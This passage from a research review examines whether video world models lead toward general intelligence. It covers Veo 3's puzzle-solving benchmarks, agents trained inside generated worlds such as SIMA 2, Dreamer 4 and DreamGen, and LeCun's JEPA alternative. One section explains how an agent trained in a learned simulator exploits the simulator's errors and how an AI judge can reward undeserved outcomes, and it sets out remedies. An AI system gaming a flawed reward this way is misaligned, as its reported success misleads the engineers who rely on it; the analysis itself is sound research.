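A bolder reply is that enough data and computing power will turn folk physics into real physics, at least in the situations that a robot can observe. The results of Kang and colleagues support this within the range of the training data, where their largest model's error was close to the limit of measurement. But it is hard for training data to cover everything a robot might meet, because situations vary in the speed of objects, the position of the robot's joints, the camera angle, the background and the task. With only ten values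 for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and two more factors would make it 10 million. A model doesn't need to see them all, because it can learn to combine familiar elements. Yet after training on 60 of the 70 possible combinations in PHYRE, the best model still broke physical laws in one in ten of its videos of the unseen combinations, which is too often for a robot that handles fragile objects.

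These studies don't show how fast that figure would fall for a model trained on the whole internet, because Kang and colleagues varied scale carefully but used narrow data, and the studies of broadly trained generators mostly compare models that differ in design as well as scale.

A model can make excellent predictions within the observed range without having learned the underlying physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It was not a video model, and it received the planets' positions as numbers, so it did not have to interpret images. It predicted the orbits very accurately. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives directly. Its predicted forces did not follow that law, but instead followed different, meaningless formulas for different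 sets of solar systems. This makes no difference when predicting a planet's next position, but it would matter to an engineer calculating how much thrust a spacecraft needs to leave its orbit, because the answer depends on the force.

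## Video models tested as general problem solvers

A video generator with unreliable physics might still be able to solve problems by generating a clip that shows the solution. This is the most ambitious claim about such models because it treats the generator itself, rather than an agent that practises in its worlds, as the system that is becoming intelligent. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue for it in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They expect video models to do for vision what language models did for text, replacing separate programs for each task with one system that can handle almost any task from an instruction. That would fall well short of AGI, but language models became broadly capable in the same way.

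### Posing a task as a video

Wiedemer and colleagues give Google's Veo 3 a written instruction and a picture to use as the first frame. Veo 3 then generates eight seconds of video, or 192 frames. For a Sudoku, the picture shows the unfinished grid, and the instruction asks for an animation in which the missing numbers appear. The tests are zero-shot, although Veo 3's training footage may well have included animations of mazes and puzzles.

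They call this way of working "chain of frames", after the chain of thought that language models write. A language model multiplying 17 by 24 does better if it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, because it can then add those results. In a chain of frames, the intermediate results are pictures. One frame shows a circle halfway through a maze, and the next shows it slightly further along.

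Video frames are only loosely comparable to a language model's reasoning steps. A language model writes its steps in order, but a diffusion model refines all the frames together in a series of passes, so a frame from the middle of the clip is not a step on the way to the last one. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined these passes in four open video models by decoding unfinished clips. Once a solution was recognisable, it mostly stayed the same. When it did change, one wrong solution usually replaced another. At every stage, fewer than 1 per cent of clips went from wrong to right, whereas language models can often correct a slip in their written working.

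### What Veo 3 could do

Wiedemer and colleagues tried 62 tasks, generated 12 clips for each, and judged the results themselves. These are some of the success rates:

| Task | Successful clips |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 100% |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 100% |
| Reduce a photograph to its outlines | 92% |
| Complete a 4 × 4 Sudoku | 67% |
| Drive a robot to a marked area | 58% |
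| Put three shapes into matching holes | 25% |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 17% |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |
| Work out a rule from example grids and apply it | 8% |

Veo 3 did best on tasks where the answer is a changed version of the picture, and it usually did worse on tasks that require several correct steps in sequence. Its scores also depend on what counts as success. When the task was to get a walnut out of an aquarium, 92 per cent of clips showed someone retrieving it with a tool, but the tool avoided passing through the glass in only 8 per cent.

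The researchers measured performance on seven other tasks using larger sets of images, bringing the total to 18,384 clips. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing edges when they kept the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program. When it outlined objects, its average overlap with the correct outlines was 0.74, about the same as for Google's image generator Nano Banana.

### One maze from prompt to score

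Mazes account for 8,000 of the clips. A typical picture shows white paths, black walls, a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. The instruction is to animate the red circle sliding along the white path and stopping on the green circle, without ever entering the black areas. The camera must stay fixed and the maze must not change. The wording is the same for every maze and contains no hint of the route.

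A program then finds the red circle in each frame and reconstructs its path. The clip fails if the circle goes through a wall or the goal moves. If the circle reaches the goal after six seconds but cuts through the corner of a wall for three frames, the program records a failure, even though a casual viewer would probably see a solved maze.

The researchers generated ten clips for each maze and counted the maze as solved if at least one clip succeeded. Veo 3 solved 39 out of 50 mazes (78 per cent) on a 5 × 5 grid, and Veo 2 solved 7 (14 per cent). Google announced the two models only about five months apart.

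The evidence is mixed on whether solving a maze frame by frame helps. Nano Banana, which draws the whole route in a single picture, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular, hand-drawn ones. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes when given them as text, but it fell behind on 9 × 9 mazes and generally did poorly when given a picture.

### What later tests found

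A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) published *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* and concluded that the models were not ready. Five experts chose cases in 12 categories, including geometry, charts and medical images. The researchers generated six clips of each case with Veo 3 and rated them good, moderate or bad. Veo 3 could pick out a prominent object and follow a short path with few branches, but it almost always failed on long routes with many branches. In geometry tasks it often kept drawing after the figure was complete, and in a task that required handling a particular cucumber, it generated a new one instead.

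The two papers disagree mainly about how to describe what Veo 3 does. Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100 per cent as a sign that it is reliable. Guo and colleagues want reliability before they call a model a reasoner, though they think Veo 3 could be useful alongside a dedicated reasoning model.

Neither paper compares its overall results with people's. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) does, using five examples of each of 100 tasks. Programs score the clips by fixed rules. In one task, a dot has to collect a key in a maze and take it to the door of the same colour. Moving through the maze earns 30 per cent of the marks, collecting the key 35, reaching the right door 25, and following the right order 10. A clip can earn more than half the marks without solving the task. People scored 97.4 out of 100,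 and the best commercial model, Sora 2, scored 54.6.

He and colleagues designed their benchmark to be fairer to video models. It uses realistic pictures, which are closer to the models' training data, and includes only tasks that at least one leading model had solved and at least one had failed in a trial. An AI judge rates how far each clip gets towards the goal and how well it keeps to the rules, and the final score is the product of the two. A clip that breaks a rule x times gets 1/(x + 1) for that rule, and the marks for all the rules are averaged. Suppose a car reaches the exit of a maze but drives through two walls, and keeps to two other rules. It gets ⅓ for the first rule and 1 for each of the others, an average of 0.78, so the clip still scores 78 out of 100. The best model, Seedance 2.0, averaged 51.0.

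*Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, tests coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, as an alternative to video models. It uses VBVR-Pro-Bench, a successor to the February 2026 test that again has 100 kinds of task with five examples of each. Each agent received the same first frame and instruction as the video models, and had one attempt and 30 minutes to write a program that drew the answer as a video. The agents could not use any image or video generator, and the benchmark's usual software scored the results. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, scored 92.3. Agents from Anthropic and Google scored 89.4 and 89.3.

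| System | *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* | He and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.4 | Not given | Not given |
| Best coding agent | Not tested | Not tested | 92.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Not tested | 51.0 | 49.9 |
| Kling | 36.9 (version 2.6) | 44.0 (version 3.0) | 39.2 (version 3.0) |
| Sora 2 | 54.6 | 36.7 | Not given |
| Veo 3.1 | 48.0 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 37.1 | 21.6 | 18.2 |
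| Wan 2.2 with extra training on puzzles | 68.5 | 41.2 | 51.7 |

All the scores are out of 100, but the tasks and scoring differ, so only scores in the same column are comparable. A different version of Wan 2.2 has the highest score of any video model on the newest test, at 67.0. Its developers trained it with the test's scoring software as the reward. According to *VR-JEPA* (2026), half of the test's tasks belong to families that appear in its training set.

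### Does a language model do the reasoning?

Google's public interface for Veo uses a language model to rewrite every prompt. If that model puts the answer in the new prompt, Veo 3 only has to illustrate it. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that this probably happened with the Sudoku, and they treat the rewriter and the video generator as a single system.

The maze results are harder to attribute to the rewriter, because the instruction doesn't describe the maze. The rewriter could help only by inspecting the picture and finding the route itself. When the researchers gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, it could not reliably solve the mazes, the robot navigation or the symmetry puzzles.

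He et al. provide further evidence that a prompt rewriter can help only to a limited extent. They wrote prompts that described the full solution as explicitly as possible, which is the most a perfect rewriter could do. Some models improved, especially commercial ones, but the gains were limited, and the models often failed to carry out solutions that the prompt spelled out. This makes it less likely that the rewriter accounts for Veo 3's successes on visual tasks, but it also means that much of the difficulty is in executing a plan rather than finding one.

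The check with Gemini 2.5 Pro will not work for newer systems. Luo and colleagues' Google agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro and code, scored 89.3 on visual puzzles, so a current language model might well solve a small maze. Researchers testing a new video model will need to switch off the rewriter, as with Gemini in Genie 4.

### One attempt or ten

The figure of 78 per cent for mazes gives Veo 3 credit for its best attempt out of ten. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

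P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Veo 3's result of 78 per cent with ten attempts is compatible with a fairly dependable solver and with one that usually fails. If all the mazes were equally hard, the result would imply that each attempt has about a 14 per cent chance of success. At the other extreme, Veo 3 might solve 39 of the 50 mazes every time and the other 11 never, in which case a single attempt at each maze would also give 78 per cent.

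Even guessing can score well when ten attempts are allowed. In one task, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture containing between one and nine of them, and the score depended on getting the number right. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts for up to 93 per cent of the pictures. Guessing a number from one to nine would be right 11 per cent of the time with one guess, but at least once in ten guesses 69 per cent of the time. Veo 2 did about as well as guessing.

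The wording of the prompt also affects the success rate. The researchers tried ten wordings on symmetry puzzles, in which Veo 3 had to mirror a coloured pattern, with one attempt per puzzle. For patterns of randomly coloured cells, the success rate ranged from 4 to 68 per cent depending on the wording. They counted a puzzle as solved if any frame of the clip was correct, because Veo 3 tends to keep changing the picture after it has finished. A user who didn't already know the answer would not know which frame to use.

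Wiedemer and colleagues reply that their results are a lower bound, since a better prompt might reveal more ability, and that success rose with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. Where a program can check the answer, as with mazes, it can pick out a correct clip from ten unreliable attempts. This makes the model a usable solver but takes ten times the computation. Developers can also use such a program to reward correct clips in training, as they did for the record-holding version of Wan 2.2.

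This reply works only where answers are easy to check. Where they aren't, one could take the most common answer from several attempts, but that helps only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. Veo 3 did worse than chance on puzzles that required it to rotate or reflect an object in the same way as an example, and taking the most common answer from more attempts made the results even worse.

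### Tasks that need exact rules

A maze can still be solved with small errors, such as a circle drifting slightly off centre, but a single wrong digit ruins a Sudoku. Many tasks that people associate with intelligence, such as mathematics and programming, are more like the Sudoku. The failures listed by Wiedemer and colleagues include solving a set of equations, finding a word in a grid of letters, and tracing every line of a figure without going over any twice. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test with 436 cases, likewise found that models produce plausible scenes more readily than correct outcomes, and that logic was among the hardest areas.

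Some of these failures may reflect poor control of the picture. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* describes a task in which the model has to delete one marked symbol from a row. Sora 2 evidently identified the right symbol, because it deleted it, but it then rearranged the others. If poor control is the main problem, training on puzzles should fix much of it.

The benchmark's developers tested this by training Wan 2.2 on up to 500,000 puzzle clips. Its score rose from 41 to 76 on new examples of familiar tasks, and from 33 to 61 on kinds of task it hadn't trained on. The second gain is better evidence of general problem-solving. But most of the improvement came from the first 200,000 clips, after which both scores levelled off far below the human scores of 96 and 99. The trained model also sometimes produced the right answer by the wrong method. In a task that required testing candidate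 pieces in a gap one by one, it could generate a convincing sequence of trial and error that didn't match how it had selected the piece.

He and colleagues tested the same trained model on their realistic tasks. Its score rose 40.5 points on tasks with the same structure as its training puzzles, 17.1 on those with a partly similar structure and 6.2 on those with a dissimilar structure. An older version of Wan, after the same training, lost 3.6 points on the dissimilar tasks. Training on puzzles evidently helps with other tasks, but much more when they share the puzzles' structure.

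The coding agents can state exact rules in code, which makes the rules much easier to follow. Once a program has the coordinates of the walls, it can keep a circle from entering them in every frame. Luo and colleagues point out that their test favours code because a program can work out most of the answers from the first frame and the instruction. The gap was largest on perception tasks, where the record-holding video model scored 48.8 and all three leading agents scored above 93. Many of these tasks involve finding and measuring shapes, which ordinary image-processing software does exactly. On tasks about transforming objects, the video model scored 84.0 and the agents scored between 88 and 93. Luo and colleagues suggest that video training may teach this skill more naturally.

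### The comparison with GPT-3

Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that video models may be approaching a "GPT-3 moment for vision". OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt a wide range of language tasks from a prompt, but it did worse than specialised models on many of them. OpenAI and others then trained language models to follow instructions and had them write out their reasoning, and general models replaced most of the specialised ones. Willison (2025), who found Wiedemer and colleagues' argument very convincing, calculates that the price of a million tokens also fell 1,200-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2022 to $0.05 for OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5 model.

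In 2025, Veo 3 resembled GPT-3 in its range and unreliability. Two 2026 models, Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, have since scored higher than the older Veo 3.1 on the two most recent tests. But these models come from different companies, and the later tests use different puzzles from Google's, so the scores can't show whether the jump from Veo 2 to Veo 3 was the start of a trend. Extra training has produced large gains, as Wiedemer and colleagues predicted, but so far mostly on tasks similar to the training puzzles, whereas instruction training helped language models with a much wider range of requests.

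It is too early to say that the comparison has failed, because the paper is only 14 months old and OpenAI took about two and a half years to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. But GPT-3 had no strong general-purpose rival at language tasks, whereas video models compete with language models that can already write programs to solve visual puzzles. On the newest test, the best video model without special training on puzzles scores little more than half as much as the best coding agent.

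Video models may have better prospects on tasks that are hard to write a program for, such as tying a knot, folding a shirt or moving a sofa through a doorway. Veo 3 failed at all three when Wiedemer and colleagues tested it.

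## Training agents and robots inside generated worlds

A world model can help a robot learn to fold a shirt just by showing what each movement would do to the cloth, even if the model can't generate the right movements itself. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's main argument for linking Genie to AGI, the agent would be the intelligent part, and the world model would supply what Parker-Holder and Fruchter call an "unlimited curriculum" of places to practise.

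The argument for training agents in generated worlds starts from language models' weakness at acting. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on an agent for 3D games, reports that two ordinary Gemini models succeeded at the agent's tasks 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of the time, despite considerable work on the prompts. The paper concludes that skill at acting does not emerge from training on text and pictures, so developers have to train it separately. Newer models may need less of this training, but it still requires practice, which is slow and sometimes dangerous on physical robots.

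### The training loop

An agent's policy is the network that turns what the agent sees, together with its instructions, into an action. Training a policy in a generated world goes like this:

1. The world model generates a scene, such as a sweet shop, from a prompt or a picture.
2. The agent receives a task, such as finding a lollipop, and its policy chooses an action, such as walking forward.
3. The world model predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the action. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat until the attempt ends. Researchers call the whole sequence a rollout.
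4. A separate procedure assigns a reward, a number that indicates how well the attempt went.
5. A training program adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.
6. After many rounds, the developers test the policy on the real task, without the world model.

Computers can repeat the first five steps continuously, but only the sixth shows whether the agent has learned anything useful outside the simulation. Developers can also use a generated world just for testing, by running a finished policy through the first four steps and skipping the update.

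### Where the reward comes from

Genie 3 only generates frames. It has no information about the agent's goal and, unlike an ordinary game, keeps no score, so the reward has to come from another source.

SIMA 2 gets its rewards from Gemini. One Gemini model sets a task that seems achievable in the current scene. Another scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted any actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of attempts.

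*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft and practises inside a world model. The recordings used to train it mark events such as obtaining an item. Part of the network learns to predict these events and supplies the rewards during practice.

Since most rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, the agent tries to maximise a discounted total:

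total = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and Dreamer 4 sets γ to 0.997. At 20 actions a second, a reward loses half its weight for every 11.5 seconds of delay. Another part of the network estimates how much reward would come after the end of a rollout, so the agent can learn tasks that take much longer than the rollouts it trains on.

Both methods rely on a learned judgement that may be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AI judges missed most of the visible physical glitches. If a lollipop appears in the agent's hand because the simulation has drifted, a judge that only looks for a lollipop will reward the agent even though it did nothing to get one. Judging whether an agent has reached a landmark is easier, and SIMA 2's tasks in Genie 3 were mostly of that kind.

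### Gains measured inside generated worlds

SIMA 2 learned to act from recordings of people playing games, then practiced in games and research simulators. When the researchers put it into photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, it could find its way to particular places, though they did not measure its success rate. At that stage they used Genie 3 only for testing.

The agent then trained in the generated worlds, with urban scenes for practice and natural ones for the final test. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom. It can't have improved on the test tasks simply by memorising the streets.

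But both sets of scenes came from Genie 3, so the agent could carry habits that suit Genie's errors from one set to the other. The scores also appear to come from the same Gemini judge that supplied the rewards. If so, some of the gain may reflect behaviour that the judge overrates. The SIMA Team describes the experiment as preliminary and did not test the agent on a physical robot.

The researchers also used the same method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. After practising on tasks that Gemini set and scored, the agent got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour. ASKA's own program determines whether a player has built a shelter, so the agent had not merely learned to get high scores from Gemini. However, ASKA is an ordinary programmed game, so this result doesn't show whether Genie's physics is good enough for training.

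NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes Julian Togelius, an associate professor there, who called SIMA 2 an interesting result. He was open-minded about its use for robots, but said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

### Gains measured on the real task

Dreamer 4 provides stronger evidence because its developers trained it in a learned simulation of Minecraft and tested it in the actual game. They built its world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first learned to copy the players and then practised inside the model, without playing the actual game during training.

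The test consisted of 1,000 hour-long sessions, each in a new random world. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of sessions, an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond.

An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and images, learned from the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in only 11 per cent of sessions. Dreamer 4 was already better than this agent when it had only copied people, so practice explains only part of the gap. Practice in the world model then raised Dreamer 4's success rates further and made it faster.

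The result shows that a policy trained in a generated world can work outside it. It is weaker evidence about general skills, because the world model covered a single game and the researchers gave the agent the intermediate tasks in order.

Dreamer 4's world model is also much narrower and more precise than Genie 3. Hafner and colleagues argue that models like Genie 3 still struggle with exact object interactions, and note that Genie 3 offers only camera movement and one general "interact" button. They had a person attempt 16 tasks inside several Minecraft world models, and the person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in the larger version of Oasis. Oasis tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks, so an agent trained in it might learn that it can build a wall without placing every block.

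One of their findings supports the hope that models can learn from internet video, which rarely records actions. When they supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model still gained 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions, as judged by one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit by another.

For physical robots, the best evidence comes from *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Nvidia. The researchers fine-tuned a video generator on footage of a robot operated by remote control, then prompted the generator for clips of the robot doing various tasks. A second network inferred the movements behind each clip, and the robot's policy learned to imitate them, without rewards or trial and error.

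| Robot and tasks | Number of tasks | Success without generated clips | Success with generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, familiar tasks | 4 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm, familiar tasks | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100 arm, familiar tasks | 2 | 21% | 45.5% |
| GR1 humanoid, new behaviours | 14 | 11.2% | 43.2% |
| GR1 humanoid, new surroundings | 13 | 0% | 28.5% |

These results come from physical robots. For most of the familiar tasks, the researchers had only 10 to 13 real demonstrations. For the new behaviours, they had real footage of the humanoid picking things up and putting them down, plus 50 generated clips per behaviour. Scores ranged from 95 per cent for watering flowers to 10 per cent for closing a lunchbox. Some tasks gave partial credit, such as half marks for picking up the bottle when the task was to pour from it.

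### Waymo and the Genie 4 robots

The self-driving company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a specialised simulator, according to The Free Press Journal. The article *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* explains that recordings from real cars contain few rare and dangerous events. Waymo's engineers can now generate these events, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, from a prompt.

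The simulator has to generate events that appear in little footage, and video models are least reliable on such events. Snow on a familiar bridge is at least a new combination of familiar things, and Kang and colleagues found that models handle such combinations much better than conditions outside their training range. Waymo's adoption of Genie 3 suggests its engineers expect the simulator to be useful. To show that the simulator improves driving, they would need to compare cars trained or tested with and without it.

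Google DeepMind's robotics experiment is at an earlier stage. In it, Gemini 4 Argon steers Genie 4 with captions. The Free Press Journal says the aim is to rehearse robot scenarios before trying them in reality. Google DeepMind calls the result "an infinite playground for robotics simulations", but gives no success rate for a physical robot.

A plausible arm movement in the simulation may be impossible for a real robot's motors to perform. To train a policy this way, Google would have to recover motor commands from the video, as Jang and colleagues did, or let the policy control the simulated robot directly.

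Google's physical robots use separate models. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) showed Gemini Robotics 2 controlling Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 as it walked to a table and picked up a watering can. This demonstrated control of a real robot, but not a gain from practising in Genie 4, which came out three months later.

### How an agent can exploit a simulator's errors

Programmers can compare the equations in a hand-written simulator with known physics, but a learned simulator has no such equations, and nothing in the training loop checks its predictions against reality. If the simulator makes a mistake in the agent's favour, the agent learns to rely on it.

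Suppose a robot has to move a cup from a counter to a tray one metre below. It earns 1 point if the cup arrives intact and loses 0.1 points for each second it takes. It can lower the cup by hand in four seconds, or it can nudge the cup off the edge and slide the tray under it, which takes about one second in all. Sliding the tray into position takes 0.7 seconds.

Suppose gravity in the world model is 2.27 metres per second squared, the average that Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured for Veo 3. A one-metre fall takes √(2/2.27) ≈ 0.94 seconds in the model, so the tray arrives in time. In reality the fall takes √(2/9.81) ≈ 0.45 seconds, so the cup hits the floor before the tray arrives.

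| Action | Reward in the model | Reward in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the cup by hand | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Nudge it and catch it | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |

Training will make the policy choose the nudge, and the robot will break every cup. The slow fall could pass for slow motion in a film, but not here, because the robot's arm moves at normal speed.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the problem. If 999 out of 1,000 test clips show someone lowering a cup, and the model predicts those rewards perfectly but is off by 1 on the one clip that shows a nudge, its average error is only 0.001. But the trained policy nudges the cup every time, so the model's error is 1 on every attempt.

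More practice can make this worse, and an unlimited supply of it gives the agent unlimited chances to find the simulator's mistakes. If 100 possible actions are all really worth 0.5, and a model's estimates of their value have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average. With 1,000 actions, it rises to about 0.82.

Using a generated world only to test a policy is less risky than training the policy there, because the policy has not adapted to the simulator's errors. If the policy fails in simulation, engineers can check the failure on a real robot. A false pass is more dangerous because it gives them no reason to look further.

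### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting real data by letting the robot try its policy, recording the broken cups and retraining the world model on the recordings. Dreamer 3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, kept collecting data from the real game as it learned. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained this way on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, which Hafner and colleagues put at 1,400 hours of play. A single physical robot would need 58 days without a break to match that, and someone would have to reset the scene after each attempt.

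Developers can also keep rollouts short and start them from real recordings, so that errors have less time to accumulate. Dreamer 4 starts its rollouts from recordings. But with short rollouts, the agent depends more on its estimate of what happens after the rollout ends, which may be wrong too. Short rollouts wouldn't prevent the mistake with the cup either, because it takes only about a second.

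A third approach is to train several world models and penalise actions on which they disagree:

score = average predicted reward − k × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose three of five models predict that the robot catches the cup, for a reward of 0.9, and the other two predict −0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.49. With k = 1, the nudge scores 0.01, far below the 0.6 for lowering the cup. But five models need roughly five times the computing power, and the method fails if they all make the same mistake. In Thozhiyoor and colleagues' tests, objects fell too slowly in the videos of all six models, so such models might well all wrongly predict that the tray arrives in time.

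Dreamer 4 has two further safeguards. Its training penalises the policy for straying too far from human play, which would discourage nudging cups off counters but also good strategies that no player had tried. Its world model also learns from ordinary play rather than mainly from successful play, since a model trained mostly on successes may predict success whatever the agent does.

DreamGen largely avoids the problem of policies exploiting a model's errors, because its policy imitates generated clips instead of searching for actions that score well in the model. The policy can still copy mistakes in the clips, and it can't use trial and error to improve on the behavior they show.

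### How accurate the simulator has to be

For training, the simulator mainly has to rank the available actions correctly. If its estimate for each action is off by less than half the real gap between the best action and the next best, the best action will still rank first. In the cup example the real gap is 0.7, so errors below 0.35 would not change which action ranks first, but the model's error on the nudge was 1.0.

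The accuracy needed therefore depends on the task. Objects that fall too slowly make no difference to an agent learning to walk to a red mushroom, but for a car on snow an error in a single quantity could be fatal. If a car brakes at speed v with friction coefficient μ, its stopping distance is

d = v²/(2μg)

At 50 kilometres an hour, a car's braking distance is about 14 metres on a dry road with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.7 and about 49 metres on snow with μ = 0.2. A car trained in a simulator that made the road white but left the friction unchanged would learn to brake far too late. An engineer could avoid this by calculating the car's movement with ordinary equations and using the world model only for the surroundings.

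DreamGen suggests that generated video can be useful for training robots even when it contains many physical errors. Most of its robot experiments used Wan 2.1, fine-tuned on footage of the robot. Zhang and colleagues later found visible glitches in 90 per cent of third-person clips from the newer Wan 2.2, though without that fine-tuning. Physical errors would count heavily against a claim that the model understands the world, but they did not stop robots from learning from its videos.

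Better physics does seem to help, though. Jang and colleagues scored eight video models on how well their robot clips followed instructions and obeyed the laws of physics, and the models with higher scores also produced better robot policies. The study didn't separate the effect of physics from that of following instructions.

### What would show that generated worlds train general skills

A convincing experiment would train two copies of the same agent with the same amount of computing power. One would practise in a wide variety of generated worlds, while the other would learn only from existing games and recordings. Outsiders would then test both on physical tasks in unfamiliar homes and workshops, including tasks for which nobody had generated any practice. They would check for themselves whether the agent had done each task instead of relying on an AI judge. If the first copy did clearly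 better, and its lead grew as the developers added more kinds of world, its practice would have taught it something general.

DreamGen comes closest, because it tested real robots on new behaviours and in new places. But the researchers generated clips specifically for the new behaviours, so the robot had in effect already been trained on them. In separate simulated tasks, the success rate rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the number of generated clips by the same factor, so each further gain needed far more clips than the last.

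If AGI means matching people at cognitive tasks, practice would have to improve the agent's reasoning, not just its physical skills. Training in games instead lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the Gemini model it started from, by 8 per cent in coding, 15 per cent in mathematics and 20 per cent in science. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, and training on a greater variety of worlds might avoid them. A rise in those scores after practice in Genie would be much stronger evidence that generated worlds can contribute to general intelligence in this narrower sense.

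## Whether general intelligence needs a model of the world learned from video

An agent that can learn from a generated world may not need one, just as pilots can learn in a simulator or in the air. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a machine cannot be generally intelligent without a model of the physical world. Others think general-purpose models will learn what they need without a dedicated world model. Researchers who do want a dedicated one disagree about whether it should generate video.

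### Four positions

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* (2025) that his company was extending Gemini into a world model that could simulate, plan and imagine new experiences, much as the brain does. He cited Veo's grasp of intuitive physics as an early sign. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, takes a similar view in *From Words to Worlds* (2025) and calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". She argues that spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, imagine and act in space, underlies much of human thought, including scientific discoveries such as the structure of DNA. She wants world models that generate consistent worlds, accept many kinds of input and respond to actions. But she does not insist on video, and her company's system produces three-dimensional scenes that users can export.

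Yann LeCun agrees that a machine needs a world model to plan, but thinks generating pixels is the wrong way to get one. He set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and later left Meta to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), to develop it.

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued for giving AI explicit, structured knowledge by combining neural networks with symbols that stand for things and their relations, and with rules for reasoning about them. He often points out that a language model can recite the rules of chess and still make an illegal move, which he takes as a sign that it keeps no stable record of the board. He makes the same criticism of video generators when objects in their clips vanish or multiply. He thinks more footage would not fix this, because the system lacks a place to record which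 objects exist.

The fourth view is that general-purpose models, trained mainly on language, code and images, will acquire whatever model of the world they need without a separate video programme. OpenAI came close to endorsing this in November 2026. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company said models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved directly applicable to robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem".

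Only the first of these four views gives systems like Sora and Genie a central role. LeCun also wants AI to learn from video, so evidence that AI can learn well from video supports his view as much as Hassabis's.

### What LeCun would predict instead of pixels

A network trained to predict the whole picture, as Sora is, spends some of its capacity on details such as flickering leaves, although nobody trying to catch a ball as it rolls along a path needs to know about them. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) lets the network leave them out. It turns both the visible and the hidden part of a video into lists of numbers, called representations, and predicts one representation from the other. In simplified form, training lowers this loss:

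L = ‖ E′(y) − P(E(x), z) ‖

- x is the part of the video that the network can see, and y is the part it has to predict.
- E is an encoder, which turns video into a representation. E′ is a second encoder, explained below.
- P is the predictor.
- z is extra information, such as the location of the hidden part or the action a robot is about to take.
- ‖ … ‖ measures the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one.

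Sora also works with compressed representations, but OpenAI trained its compression network to let a decoder restore the picture, so the representations have to keep details such as the leaves. JEPA trains without a decoder, so its encoder can drop whatever it can't predict.

This freedom can lead to collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every video, so the prediction is always perfect but the network has learned nothing. V-JEPA, Meta's version for video, avoids this by making E′ a slowly updated copy of E and not adjusting it directly to reduce the loss. Training therefore can't simply move the target towards the prediction. This works in practice, but the encoder may still discard something that matters, such as a thin wire across the path, and developers can't notice the omission by watching a clip.

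LeCun has also argued that networks which predict pixels blur together all the possible futures. Diffusion models largely avoid this problem because their repeated passes produce one sharp outcome. His argument about wasted effort still stands, and researchers can test it by comparing the two designs on the same task.

### Testing JEPA's grasp of physics

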